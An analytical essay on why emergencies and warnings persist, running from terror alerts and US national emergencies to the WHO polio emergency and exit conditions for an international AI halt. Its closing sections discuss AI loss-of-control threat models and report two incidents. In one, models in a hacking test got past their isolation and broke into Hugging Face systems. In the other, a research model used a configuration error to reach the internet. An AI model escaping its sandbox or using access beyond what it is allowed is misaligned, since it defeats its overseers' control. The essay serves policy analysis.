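Later work supplied such measurements for Denmark and Germany. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* describes a questionnaire on weariness with COVID-19 advice, which researchers gave to 34,582 people in the two countries. People with higher scores reported following the advice less. Because weary people might differ in other ways, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they manipulated the motivation of 1,584 participants, and demotivated participants said they intended to comply less. This is decent evidence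 that fatigue exists and matters, although the online experiment measured stated intentions rather than months of real behaviour.

People also seem less willing to accept a measure in advance if it will last longer. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which a longer lockdown reduced public acceptance far more than a stricter one did. But surveys of actual support gave mixed results. American support for social distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then held steady until November.

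A forecast of fatigue can also do harm, even if it is partly right, because it gives officials a reason to wait. Some governments that were slow to impose restrictions, including Britain's, had cited doubts about whether the public would keep to them, according to *Flagging vs rising adherence*, an account of how the Petherick study came about.

### Nine years of colour-coded terror alerts

The US government ran a national terrorism warning system from 2002 to 2011. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five colours, from green for low risk to red for severe. The Department of Homeland Security said it used the colours to inform officials and the public so they could take protective measures. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle level.

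In 2009 a government task force found public indifference to the alert system at best and, at worst, "a disturbing lack of public confidence" in it, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). CBS News reported that members of the public who sent in comments compared the system to the boy who cried wolf, and one wrote that its only benefit was material for comedians.

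The official reasons for dropping the system concerned its design, although its history sounds like fatigue. The task force blamed a lack of credibility and clarity, Thomas and Ryan (2011) reported in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*. It also wanted alerts for particular regions or sectors, according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *HSAC meeting minutes* (2009). In an extract from its report on the website Security Debrief, the task force added that no staff had the job of managing alerts in a crisis, and called for set criteria for issuing them. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Current Threat Level* that a change of colour left people with no idea what to do.

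The length of the alert probably made these faults worse. People learn nothing new from a level that stays at yellow for years, and the task force wanted to make blue the normal level, according to Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. A clear and specific warning might still have held attention for nine years, but nobody tried one. The system that replaced the color-coded one in April 2011 issued alerts about specific threats, each with an end date.

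Officials kept responding to the colour alerts after the public had stopped. Agencies had standing instructions for each colour and followed them even when people joked about the system. The Heritage Foundation cites some estimates that each week at orange cost the federal government $1 billion.

### An American emergency from 1979

Legal emergencies rely on such standing instructions much more than on public attention. Becky Little recounts on the History Channel's website that in the 1970s the US Congress discovered four national emergencies still in force, including President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the act, each emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses must consider every six months whether to end it.

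President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and froze Iranian government property. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but the emergency has continued. The latest renewal, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), is dated 3 November 2026. It gives two reasons: relations "have not yet normalized", and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements they made in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. It does not mention the 2026 war with Iran.

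Renewal has become a formality. The notice renewing the Iran emergency was one of four that reached the Congressional Record on 5 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026). The House met for two minutes that day and the Senate for 29 seconds.

The rules still bind, however. President Clinton declared a second Iran emergency in 1995, and most of today's trade sanctions on Iran rest on it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by a legal research institute in New York, shows that presidents expanded the 1995 emergency by executive order six times between 2010 and February 2026. Banks take such orders seriously. In 2014, when the Sudan emergency was 17 years old, the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions, mostly on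 Sudan but also on Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion.

The sanctions' current effect on Iran is harder to judge. The rial fell to a record low of 3 million to the dollar on 29 November 2026, according to PBS News' *Iranians feel the pain of the U.S. military blockade* (2026), but a naval and military blockade was also hurting the economy at the time. The argument that the sanctions have kept their force therefore depends on decades of compliance by banks and companies rather than on the rial's fall.

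A possible lapse in the 1995 emergency made no visible difference. The Brennan Center says the emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018, because President Obama had renewed it early, on 13 January 2017, and the next renewal came on 12 March 2018. This is debatable, since the Act bases the deadline on the anniversary of the declaration, in mid-March. Officials and banks kept treating the sanctions as valid, much as governments carried on through the gaps in WHO's polio recommendations.

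### About fifty emergencies at once

The Act did not stop emergencies from accumulating. Early in 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50 in force, compared with the four that had alarmed Congress. The Brennan Center lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, 47 of which presidents had made or renewed within the previous year. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump again renewed the emergency that President Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

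Presidents are also declaring new emergencies faster. They declared about seven per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. The Brennan Center lists 11 declared by President Trump in roughly the first 53 weeks of his second term.

An emergency can also remain in place after its rules have ended. President Bush declared one in 2003 to protect a development fund for Iraq. President Obama ended the substantive protections in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the main emergency law on economic powers does not authorise tariffs, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* notes. The White House withdrew tariffs it had imposed under that law, but a month later it renewed the trade emergency it had used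 to justify them. An emergency's age is therefore a poor guide to its force, which depends on the powers a government attaches to it and whether courts allow them.

Oversight has weakened the most. For decades, Congress ignored its duty to review emergencies every six months. The original Act let both houses end an emergency without the president's approval, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision forced Congress to change the procedure, and a president can now veto the attempt. The Brennan Center's list shows that Congress has ended only one emergency, the one over COVID-19, in 2023.

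How much harm this did is disputed. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019, apart from the economic powers. In Goitein's account, presidents showed restraint until Trump declared an emergency that year to pay for a border wall, without any sudden crisis. If she is right, the system depended for four decades on presidents' self-restraint rather than on the yearly deadline, while Congress let its own check weaken. In November 2026 the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver proposed short expiry periods, congressional approval and closer court review, according to *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026).

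### France made emergency powers ordinary

France ended its state of emergency but kept some of the emergency powers. President François Hollande declared the emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, when attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. He used a 1955 law, passed during the Algerian war, that let officials order house searches and confine people to a particular area without asking a judge first.

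A French state of emergency lasts 12 days unless parliament extends it, and parliament extended the one declared in November 2015 six times. On 14 July 2016 Hollande said that it would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament added six more months. Leaders put off ending emergencies partly because an exit that looks safe can become politically impossible within hours.

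Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Within weeks of the declaration, they confined about two dozen climate activists ahead of the United Nations climate conference in Paris. In 2016 they barred people from demonstrations against a labour law.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new counter-terrorism law wrote versions of four of its powers into ordinary law. Officials could still set up security zones, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. The new law was narrower, since it covered only terrorism and required a judge's approval for searches. Parliament set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020, then postponed the expiry, and in 2021 made them permanent.

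French legislators debated and voted at every stage, unlike the US Congress over Iran. Their regular votes improved the safeguards but did not end the powers. Moving the powers into ordinary law helped by giving judges a role they had lacked. But it also made exceptional limits on liberty normal, and people could no longer demand an end to the emergency because there was no longer one in force.

### When long measures keep their force

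Penalties are the clearest difference between the measures that lasted and those that faded. Nobody could punish a citizen for ignoring a yellow alert, but a bank that breaks sanctions risks a ruinous fine, so it employs people to follow the rules even when its directors aren't thinking about Iran. Violations by banks are also easier to find, because there are few large banks and they keep records.

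The burden a measure imposes also matters, especially if it grows. Mask wearing spread while distancing declined, under the same governments in the same pandemic. An American president can renew the Iran emergency with a signature, whereas ending it would mean giving up leverage over a hostile state. Emergencies lapsed quietly when nobody had a reason to renew them. For example, the Brennan Center can find no renewal or formal end for the American emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic.

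Presidents renew the emergencies that are still useful to them, so the old ones that survive are a biased sample and are bound to look strong. The Iran case shows that an emergency can keep its force for 47 years, but not that most would.

Warnings stay effective longer when they tell people what to do, admit uncertainty and change when the danger changes. The experiments on forecasts support the point about uncertainty. The other two points rest mainly on the failure of the colour-coded alert, which had so many faults that nobody can say which one made it fail. Measures that depend on voluntary sacrifice also seem to require confidence that other people are making the same sacrifice.

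Like the Iran emergency, the polio emergency is a formal legal status that officials renew on a schedule. But in practice it works as a warning, much like the colour-coded alert, because it carries no penalties. Only the visa rules that other countries imposed on travellers came close to sanctions.

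## Why has the polio emergency not been ended or replaced?

In October 2020, according to WHO, members of the Emergency Committee recognised "concerns regarding the lengthy duration of the polio PHEIC". Over the next three years, they moved gradually towards replacing the emergency with standing recommendations, a form of advice that doesn't depend on a PHEIC. They then stopped discussing the subject in their published reasoning.

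### How the committee raised the question and dropped it

At first the committee answered the concerns by applying the legal definition of an emergency. In October 2020 and February 2021 it concluded that the situation was extraordinary, that the risk of international spread was growing and that countries still needed to coordinate. This was convincing at the time because WHO had counted more than three times as many type 2 cases in 2020 as in 2019, and the committee thought the risk of wild virus spreading abroad might be at its highest since 2014.

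By November 2021 wild virus had receded. The committee justified continuing the emergency by pointing to "significant risks" that remained despite progress, according to WHO, and called the next three months critical. This reason was looser than earlier ones, because many diseases pose significant risks without being international emergencies.

In June 2022 the committee said it was important to explore "alternative IHR measures in the future" (WHO, 2022). It repeated the remark that autumn in the *Statement of the thirty-third Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (WHO, 2022), but kept the emergency in place because wild virus had reached southern Africa.

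On 16 August 2023, a week after WHO issued its first standing recommendations, for COVID-19, the committee discussed standing recommendations for polio as an alternative to the PHEIC. According to CGTN's *WHO* (2023), members considered asking a review committee to advise Tedros on the option. They decided it was too early to end the PHEIC, partly because doing so "may send the wrong message at a critical juncture". They raised the same option in December. In March 2024 they again stressed the need to explore alternatives, according to *Public health round-up* (2024), a news column in WHO's *Bulletin*.

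In July 2024 the committee still thought it too early to end the emergency, but WHO's account of the meeting no longer mentions how long the emergency had lasted or the alternatives to it. The members noted that amendments to the IHR had not yet taken effect, and they may have been waiting to see whether the new rules offered something better. Wild virus was also spreading again in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which made it a bad time to discuss ending the emergency.

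The amended rules were in force when the committee met in October 2025 and January 2026. WHO's long statements on the two meetings contain nothing about the emergency's length, standing recommendations or a review committee. In May 2026 the committee again agreed unanimously that polio was a PHEIC, according to The Kabul Tribune's *WHO Extends Global Polio Emergency as Afghanistan and Pakistan Remain Endemic*. WHO appears never to have convened a review committee on polio.

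### What standing recommendations are

The IHR define standing recommendations as non-binding advice on "specific ongoing public health risks", for routine or periodic use. Articles 16 and 53 set out the rules. Claudia Nannini, a WHO lawyer, and Gian Luca Burci, a professor of international law, compare them with temporary recommendations in their commentary for ASIL. The main differences are these:

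| | Temporary recommendations | Standing recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A declared PHEIC | An ongoing health risk, with or without a PHEIC |
| Expert advice | Emergency Committee | Review Committee convened for the purpose |
| Duration | Three months unless extended | No limit in the IHR |
| World Health Assembly | No duty to submit them | Director-General must submit them for its consideration |

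Either the Director-General or a member state can propose standing recommendations. The Director-General must consult a Review Committee of independent experts before issuing any, and can change or withdraw them later. The measures can come from the same list as those in temporary recommendations, so WHO could keep asking Pakistan to vaccinate travellers and check their certificates.

Nannini and Burci think the drafters probably wanted the Assembly to have some political oversight of long-lasting measures that affect travel and trade. For polio this would be a real change, because health ministers would have to consider advice that a small group of experts and the Director-General now settle between them. But the Assembly would only have to give the advice "consideration", which it could do by taking note of it.

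A drawback of standing recommendations is that they have no time limit. Unless the Director-General gave them an end date, they could stay in force for years without anyone reviewing them. The three-monthly review of polio has become routine, but it at least brings experts together to look at the data.

### The COVID-19 and mpox exits

Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency on 5 May 2023 and the mpox emergency six days later, but WHO's temporary recommendations stayed in place for three more months. Standing recommendations followed on 9 August for COVID-19 and 21 August for mpox. They were the first issued since governments adopted the IHR in 2005.

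The new advice was mostly about keeping up ordinary public health work. WHO asked countries to revise their COVID-19 plans, maintain surveillance, and keep reporting deaths, illness and genetic sequences. It also asked for national mpox plans and laboratory testing for mpox. Tedros set the COVID-19 advice to expire on 30 April 2025 and the mpox advice to expire on 20 August 2024.

It is hard to say how well the recommendations worked, because nobody is responsible under the IHR for checking whether governments follow them. The standing recommendations for mpox did not prevent another emergency. Tedros declared one on 14 August 2024, six days before they were due to expire, after a newer strain spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to neighbouring countries. He extended the standing recommendations for a year and added temporary ones for the countries affected by the upsurge. Mpox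 was still a PHEIC in February 2025, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2025), and Tedros ended the emergency that September.

WHO's response to mpox is evidence that it can end an emergency, keep some advice in force and declare a new emergency when the danger changes. It is weaker evidence that WHO ended the first mpox emergency too soon, because a different strain had driven that emergency and keeping it open would not have stopped the new strain from evolving. By declaring a second emergency, WHO also told governments that something new had happened, which extending the first would not have done.

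COVID-19 was still spreading in every part of the world when Tedros ended that emergency, and he described it as an established and ongoing health issue. WHO can therefore end a PHEIC while a disease is still spreading internationally, if the spread is no longer extraordinary. But governments still aim to eradicate polio, which nobody was trying to do with COVID-19, and an exported case of polio can undo years of work towards that goal.

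### What would be lost by ending it

The best reason for caution is that poliovirus is still spreading and WHO can't always tell where. From 12 October 2025, border closures stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the regional laboratory in Islamabad. According to WHO, when the committee met in January 2026, it knew of nine Afghan cases of wild polio in 2025. The eventual total was 21. If the committee had ended the emergency because cases appeared to be falling, it would have relied on figures that missed more than half of the Afghan cases.

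Polio's continuing spread is a good reason to keep vaccinating and testing, but it doesn't determine which legal instrument WHO should use. Still, Tedros can't end the PHEIC merely because another instrument would suit polio better. To meet the legal test, he would have to argue, as with COVID-19, that yearly spread has become normal.

Emergency status also once gave countries access to a better vaccine. In November 2020 WHO listed nOPV2, the newer type 2 oral vaccine, for emergency use. This procedure lets countries use an unlicensed product during a PHEIC after experts have reviewed the existing data, and nOPV2 was the first vaccine listed this way. WHO did not expect full licensing before 2022. Without the listing, countries would have had to keep fighting type 2 outbreaks with the older vaccine, which is more likely to start new ones.

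This was probably the most useful thing the PHEIC did for polio after its first few years. But the benefit has mostly ended, because WHO gave nOPV2 its regular approval, called prequalification, in December 2023, and countries no longer need an emergency to use it. Similar vaccines against types 1 and 3 are in development, and they could renew this reason for keeping the emergency if an outbreak made them urgent before they were licensed.

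The Global Polio Eradication Initiative wrote in May 2023 that the designation also allows a faster response, emergency funding and measures such as vaccinating travellers. But outbreak responses have been slow since the pandemic, and the designation did not prevent the budget cuts for 2026.

If the emergency ended, the travel measures would be easy to keep, since standing recommendations can include them. International travel rules can also last for decades without an emergency. Many countries require proof of yellow fever vaccination, which is recorded on the same form as polio vaccination. Saudi Arabia required polio vaccination from some pilgrims eight years before Chan declared the polio emergency. Governments might take advice less seriously without the word "emergency", but nobody has tested this for polio.

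The committee's remaining worry, that ending the emergency would send the wrong message, deserves more weight in late 2026 than it did in 2023, because wild cases are rising and aid budgets are shrinking. A finance ministry looking for savings could cite the end of the emergency as proof that it no longer needs to fund work against polio.

The problem with this argument is that it always applies. The committee called the coming months critical in November 2021 and spoke of a critical juncture in August 2023. WHO reported that in October 2025 the committee saw a "critical opportunity" to stop wild virus in the first half of 2026. Ending the emergency seems negligent when cases are high, and when they are low it seems to endanger eradication that is within reach. If the signal alone were enough to justify a PHEIC, WHO could not end this one before eradication. WHO could soften the message by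 issuing standing recommendations on the day it ended the emergency, which it did not do for COVID-19 or mpox.

### What keeping it costs

An alert that can only be on or off suits a sudden outbreak better than a risk that rises and falls for decades. It can produce odd results, as in Germany, where WHO's strictest advice applied because of the two Hamburg sewage samples. Germany's leaders were supposed to declare a national emergency and stop residents from travelling abroad without proof of polio vaccination, but it is hard to imagine them doing either.

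But the committee could fix much of this without ending the emergency. It already gives milder advice to countries that have imported type 2 virus but show no local transmission, and could do the same for wild virus. The class system also gives travel clinics more detail about the level of risk than the PHEIC alone, though a minister who hears only that polio is still an emergency misses that detail.

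Critics can also argue that an emergency this long weakens the meaning of the word. From May 2023 until August 2024 polio was the world's only PHEIC. In 2023 it caused 12 known cases of paralysis from wild virus in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and 527 from vaccine-derived virus worldwide. Viral hepatitis kills about 1.3 million people a year, according to the column in WHO's *Bulletin* that reported the polio emergency's extension in March 2024. The comparison is a little unfair, because a PHEIC is a judgement about international spread and the need for coordination, not the number of deaths. But most people outside public health would expect an international emergency to be one of the world's most urgent health problems.

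Some governments seem to treat the word "emergency" lightly. In January 2026 the committee complained that infected countries had not consistently declared polio a national emergency, which was the first thing Chan asked of them in 2014. After WHO declared COVID-19 a PHEIC on 30 January 2020, many governments also did little until March, when Tedros began calling it a pandemic.

The polio emergency was almost six years old by then and may have contributed to that weak reaction, but there are simpler explanations. The term is obscure, few people outside China had died, and governments were reluctant to disrupt their economies. As with fatigue, the evidence makes the damage plausible but doesn't prove it. Any damage would also mostly affect responses to other diseases, so a committee that meets only to consider polio has little reason to weigh it.

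### Would it help to aim for control instead?

The emergency has no reachable end partly because the campaign aims to eradicate polio. In a 2006 paper in *Science*, Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner argued that the world should aim for "effective control" instead. Arita and Fenner had helped lead the eradication of smallpox. Polio is harder to eradicate than smallpox because most infected people have no symptoms, so health workers can't find and isolate every carrier. The last infections are also in places where war or political bans keep vaccinators away. Governments could save more lives by spending the money on other diseases.

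A policy of controlling polio instead of eradicating it would change when the emergency could end. The natural end point for eradication is certification that the virus is gone. Under a control policy, WHO could set a tolerable level, such as a maximum number of cases a year and no lasting outbreaks outside the countries where polio is endemic, and end the emergency while some virus remained. The case for calling polio "extraordinary" would also weaken, since it depends on how close the world is to eradicating the disease. Measles and cholera cross borders every year without being PHEICs, and polio could be treated the same way.

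Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens compared polio eradication with control in *The Lancet* in 2007. They found that eradication, if it was technically possible, would cost less over time and leave fewer people paralysed. A country that controls polio has to keep vaccinating at a high level indefinitely, and cases rebound if vaccination falls. In their model, wavering commitment led to failure, higher total costs and many more cases.

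Events since then support both sides. The resurgence after 2021 shows how quickly polio can return when immunity drops, so a low level of cases is not stable. Control would also mean vaccinating against polio indefinitely, and countries that kept using the live vaccine would occasionally start outbreaks. But after two more decades of missed targets, it looks less certain that eradication meets the condition of being technically possible.

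Aiming to control polio rather than eradicate it would make the emergency easier to end, but it wouldn't make the vaccination work much easier. Governments have shown no interest in that change, and reaffirmed the goal of eradication as recently as February 2026. They could also end the emergency and keep that goal. The eradication campaign ran for 26 years before the WHO declared polio an international emergency in 2014, and smallpox was eradicated long before that emergency status existed.

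### Why the new tier does not help

Before the 2024 IHR amendments, several governments, including the United States, proposed intermediate levels of alert below a PHEIC. Such a level might have suited polio well. The amendments instead added the pandemic emergency, a level above a PHEIC. Its definition requires wide spread, overstretched health systems and serious disruption, or a high risk of these, as well as a need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

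Polio arguably comes close to meeting two of these conditions. It is present in dozens of countries, and in January 2026 the committee called for a whole-of-government approach in Afghanistan and Pakistan. But polio isn't overwhelming hospitals or disrupting trade, so it was easy for the committee to decide that it does not qualify.

The higher tier gives WHO a stronger term for an event like COVID-19, which may limit how much a long polio emergency weakens other alarms. But it doesn't change polio's position, because the Director-General still has no lower tier for a disease that remains dangerous but has lasted too long to be called an emergency. Standing recommendations are still the closest thing to one, and they were available before the amendments.

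### Nobody has much reason to act

Tedros could convene a review committee on polio at any time, and any state bound by the IHR could propose standing recommendations. Neither has happened, and the most likely reason is that officials risk more by ending the emergency than by extending it. Hardly anyone will notice if they extend it once too often, but if they end it shortly before an outbreak, they will have to explain their decision.

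If Tedros had ended the emergency in August 2023, when the committee was discussing alternatives, many people would have blamed him for the resurgence in 2024, although immunity had fallen before then. He could have declared a new emergency, as he did for mpox, but that would have looked like an admission of error.

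## Why might an AI halt last indefinitely?

If Tedros ended the polio emergency too early, he could declare a new one. Governments that ended an AI halt too early might be unable to correct the mistake, because most proposals for a halt are meant to prevent people from permanently losing control of AI systems. Governments would therefore have more reason to be cautious about ending a halt than Tedros has with the polio emergency, and the halt would be more likely to drag on.

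A conditional AI halt would stop training only once an agreed danger sign appeared. The sign could be a test result, such as one showing that a model can copy itself to other computers without help, or an incident in which a model escapes its developer's control. Governments would need to agree only on what would convince them to halt, even if they disagree today about how dangerous AI is.

### What the main proposals say about ending

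In November 2024, Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time*. He built on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers had recommended in *Science* that year. Under the treaty, the United States, China and other signatories would halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI Safety Institutes, which test models for governments, would decide when AI was too close.

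Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) extended the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would face audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects catastrophe if present methods are used to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It wants a halt without waiting for further signs of danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations), about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.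 Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. States would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that, unlike the 2023 call, the statement did not ask for a temporary pause.

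In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how such agreements should end, a subject he says has received little attention. His example is a limit on training computation agreed by NATO's members and China.

| | Barten's 2024 proposal | MIRI's draft | October 2025 statement | Finke's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt | AI comes too close to loss of control | States join; no further danger sign needed | Nothing further; the ban should start now | States join |
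| Who decides | AI Safety Institutes | An Executive Council, at first the US and China | Not stated | The signatories, advised by a new organisation |
| What stops | Potentially unsafe training | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Development of superintelligence | Training above a computation limit |
| How long it lasts | Not stated | Potentially decades | Until both conditions are met | Five years to agree exit conditions, then until they are met |
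| Review | Not stated | States can change the thresholds | Not stated | A decision after five years |
| What ends it | Not stated | Consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI project | "Broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in" | Conditions agreed later, or expiry if states can't agree on any |

Barten did allow exceptions for individual models. A laboratory could keep developing a general-purpose AI if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a level he says society accepts for nuclear reactors. If enough models passed, the halt would in effect be over, though his article doesn't say who would declare it over.

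The two conditions in the October 2025 statement are hard to apply because the signatories didn't say which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure public support. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts, if surveyed now, would give many contradictory answers about AI's risks and how to address them.

Miotti and Wasil's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the computation threshold, which it sets at 10²¹ FLOP. But states could debate the threshold every year without ever deciding whether the halt should end.

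Older treaties offer little guidance on when to end an AI halt. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most only describe how a single state can leave.

### Evidence of control is harder to get than evidence of danger

One convincing demonstration can start a halt. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's suggestion to test, in a randomised trial, whether AI helps non-experts create biological weapons. If the trial clearly shows that it does, governments would have a reason to halt AI development.

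To end the halt, somebody has to show that a more capable system will stay under control in situations nobody has tried. Scholefield and colleagues point out that small changes in the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's results, and that testers can't anticipate every way AI could cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

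Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe as far as that ability goes. Developers could not rely on this argument after a halt if the halt began because models had acquired the dangerous abilities. They would instead have to show that a model able to escape human control wouldn't do so, or that people could stop it.

Barten's threshold, a risk of 0.002% a year or one in 50,000, illustrates how demanding this could be. If systems run for a total of *n* years without a failure, the usual statistical rule puts the yearly risk below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show from experience alone that the risk is below one in 50,000, a laboratory would need about 150,000 failure-free years, such as 1,000 systems running for 150 years each. This also assumes that the systems fail independently, but copies of one model share the same flaws.

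So the case for safety would have to rest mainly on understanding how the system works. Nuclear engineers can argue this way because they know their components well, but AI developers are much further from being able to do so. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI describes safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence, as an aspiration. It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

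Finke gives an example of how a good test result can mislead. In a test of defences against misuse, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

The signatories might also disagree about what they were trying to prove. One government may worry most about rogue AI, another about engineered pandemics or mass unemployment. Finke warns that companies would try to meet the wording of an exit condition regardless of its purpose, while opponents of AI could try to prolong the halt, even by staging incidents. Under MIRI's condition of a global AI project, any state whose participation was required could keep the halt in force by staying out.

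### The halt could hold back the research needed to end it

Scher and colleagues argue that far harder problems in making AI act as people intend (alignment) will probably appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could no longer recover from a failure. If they are right, the halt forbids the systems that researchers most need to understand. Safety researchers could spend decades on existing models and still not know whether their methods would work on stronger ones.

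This problem is serious but may be solvable. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing AI, and small training runs would remain legal. Better tools for reading a model's internal workings, or mathematical proofs about its behaviour, might carry over to larger systems. A monitored international project could build slightly stronger models under tight controls. But Finke notes that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable, and an international project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation.

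If a failure would be irreversible, researchers cannot risk building stronger systems to learn from them, so MIRI's critics cannot simply propose that as the answer. The lack of evidence then becomes a reason to extend the halt.

A long halt might also need to become stricter. People keep finding ways to train better models with the same computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows more capable AI each year. Governments would have to lower the limit or restrict research on algorithms more tightly. Scher and colleagues propose research restrictions for this reason, but admit that new development methods could still weaken the agreement.

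### The case for a short halt with a fixed end

Supporters of a short halt can answer that exit conditions nobody knows how to meet amount to a permanent ban. If the halt has an end date, everyone can tell when it is over, and governments may be more willing to sign if they know what they are giving up. Finke rates fixed time limits highly on both clarity and precedent. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years.

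People also die when cures are delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a halt of several decades could result in a great many preventable deaths.

A halt may also stop working after a while. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On those estimates, an incomplete halt gains a limited amount of time and then mainly changes who is ahead.

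A halt with a fixed end date could expire while the danger remains. New START has expired, but the weapons it limited still exist. As Finke points out, developers who expected an AI halt to end on schedule could spend the time preparing to expand. They would also know when to lobby against an extension. A short halt best suits a problem that engineers already know how to fix.

Finke recommends combining a deadline with exit conditions. A new organisation would have five years to propose the conditions, which would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the signatories couldn't agree on any, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. That is about as long as the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre.

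This deadline limits only the time for agreeing on conditions. Once states accept them, the restrictions could last as long as the conditions remain unmet. A state that wanted the halt to end would therefore do better to reject every condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide the matter if unanimity seemed too unlikely.

### Pacing instead of stopping

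Most newer proposals from industry are for slowing AI down. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed. That September, Amodei called for a slower pace and said progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that pacing is not stopping and that his company would not wait for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*.

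Pacing avoids the problem of one distant exit, but developers would face a smaller version of that problem at every step, because somebody has to judge whether the next level is safe enough. Developers haven't yet settled how to make that judgment. Altman presented three proposals to his employees in October, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses how hard it will be to get all the frontier developers to agree. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

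In September OpenAI went somewhat further than pacing, at least on paper, by promising to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Governments have not joined in. Members of both houses of the US Congress have asked MIRI for concrete legislative proposals, according to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. But in the July 2026 version of their agreement, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

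### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has already paused some of its training twice. The first pause came after its models, during a test of their hacking abilities, got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in its safety rules.

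According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Many other tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

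The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI cut off internet access for frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

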